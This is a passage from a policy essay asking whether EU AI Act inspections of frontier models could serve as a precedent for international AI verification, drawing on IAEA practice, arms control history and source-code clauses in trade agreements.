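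The Commission's decisions also bind companies directly, and the EU courts can review those decisions. Treaties, by contrast, usually bind governments, which then have to pass laws. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct verification, in which another state or an international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification through a domestic regulator. Governments are likely to prefer direct verification when they are checking on others, because the information is more reliable, and indirect verification when they are being inspected, because it lets them keep their most valuable secrets within the country.

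Indirect inspection may be the most realistic way to make the EU arrangement part of an international system. The AI Office would continue to inspect models, American and Chinese regulators would do the same at home, and an international body would check that each regulator applied the agreed standards. Civil aviation already works roughly like this. However, each government would have to trust a rival's regulator.

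Even friendly regulators may withhold some information from each other. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the AI Office and AISI, suggests that the two should share incident reports but separately monitor highly sensitive incidents, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The EU's inspections also differ in purpose, because the AI Office checks whether a product is safe, while a treaty inspector would check whether a state had violated the treaty, perhaps by secretly training a banned model. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those might be the systems an arms control treaty most needs to cover.

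A rival government would probably demand stronger evidence than a product regulator needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the top level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level and considers the top two not yet feasible.

The IAEA checks for deception by comparing what a state declares with what inspectors find and what public sources reveal. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's verification tools. She thinks researchers could build a database of public information soon, but rates compulsory lists of data centre hardware as unlikely because no central body can demand them. The Commission could fill a small part of that gap by asking providers what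 hardware they used to train a model, if the answer bore on their compliance, but it has no general power to make a country's data centres list their chips.

### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements are some of the best evidence of what governments already accept. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars each country from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, from the others' companies as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using their software. But a regulator or court may require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

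An access decision under the AI Act would fit that exception well, since it names a model, states a purpose and comes with a duty of confidentiality. A law requiring every developer to deposit its code with the government before release probably would not.

The EU's own agreements are stricter in some ways. Article 8.73 of its agreement with Japan forbids either side from requiring access to the source code of the other's companies, whether or not access is a condition of sale. The article has exceptions for competition cases, intellectual property and public procurement, but not for regulators in general. A Japanese developer might complain to its government that Article 92 of the AI Act violates this rule. The EU would probably answer that the agreement allows measures necessary for purposes such as public security and health.

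Article 207 of the EU's agreement with the UK starts from a similar ban. One exception covers demands by a regulator under laws that protect the public safety of users online, again with safeguards against disclosure. The Commission could use this exception for a chatbot that gives users dangerous advice. It would have to stretch the wording to cover a model that attacks hospitals, though the general exceptions might help there too.

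| Clause | What it forbids | Exception most useful to an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 | Demanding source code as a condition of market access | Specific investigations, inspections and enforcement |
| EU–Japan, Article 8.73 | Demanding source code | General exceptions, such as public security |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Demanding source code | Public safety of users online |

These clauses do not mention model weights and probably do not protect them, because weights are not a program that people write. A developer could therefore have a treaty argument for withholding its training code but not its weights.

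American developers cannot use the USMCA against the EU, which is not a party to it. The US has also become less supportive of such clauses. In 2023 it withdrew its support for a source-code rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate technology at home.

The clauses modestly support the precedent argument. The US, home to most frontier developers, has accepted that a foreign regulator may see an American company's code in a particular case if it keeps the code secret. But it accepted this for two neighbours, each enforcing its own laws in its own market. It did not agree to international inspectors, let alone to having them work in California.

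### Inspection without the home state

A sceptic could read the same events as proof that inspection hardly works without the home state's consent. The developers' home governments have not agreed to let the EU inspect them. In June, an American export order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models, and Washington has threatened tariffs over EU fines. The Commission cannot send officials to a data centre in Texas, and fining a developer does not give it access to the model.

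The history of arms control supports the sceptic. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed agreements during the Cold War, and the first deals of the 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. American inspectors later spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, but Moscow had agreed to their presence and had its own inspectors at a plant in Utah. The EU has little to offer the US in return for inspecting OpenAI.

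States that agree to inspections also keep ways to avoid them. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003. American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator, and propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

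A dispute over financial audits is a partial counterexample. For more than a decade, China stopped the American audit regulator from properly inspecting Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and by December the regulator said it had complete access. Market pressure can therefore persuade a home state to allow inspections, but the inspectors still had to wait for China to agree. The EU would find it harder to apply such pressure, because many European businesses depend on American models and the US government can retaliate.

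The EU's experience could still help answer one common objection to inspection, that it would expose trade secrets. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared for its companies' confidential business information. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* reports a similar argument from sceptics of an AI treaty, that countries would refuse any checks that might leak trade secrets. If the Commission examined frontier models for several years without a serious leak, that would weaken the argument for commercial secrets. The argument would remain strong for military secrets, because existing secure hardware may not withstand an attack by a major power.

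On present evidence, I think the sceptic is mostly right about the politics. The EU has written usable rules for examining models and keeping the findings confidential, but it has not shown that a government will let outsiders inspect its leading companies. The first access decision against an American developer will be a much better test. Negotiators of a future treaty will be able to cite it as a precedent if the US government lets the company comply and nothing leaks. If the government forbids compliance, they will know that they need its consent first.
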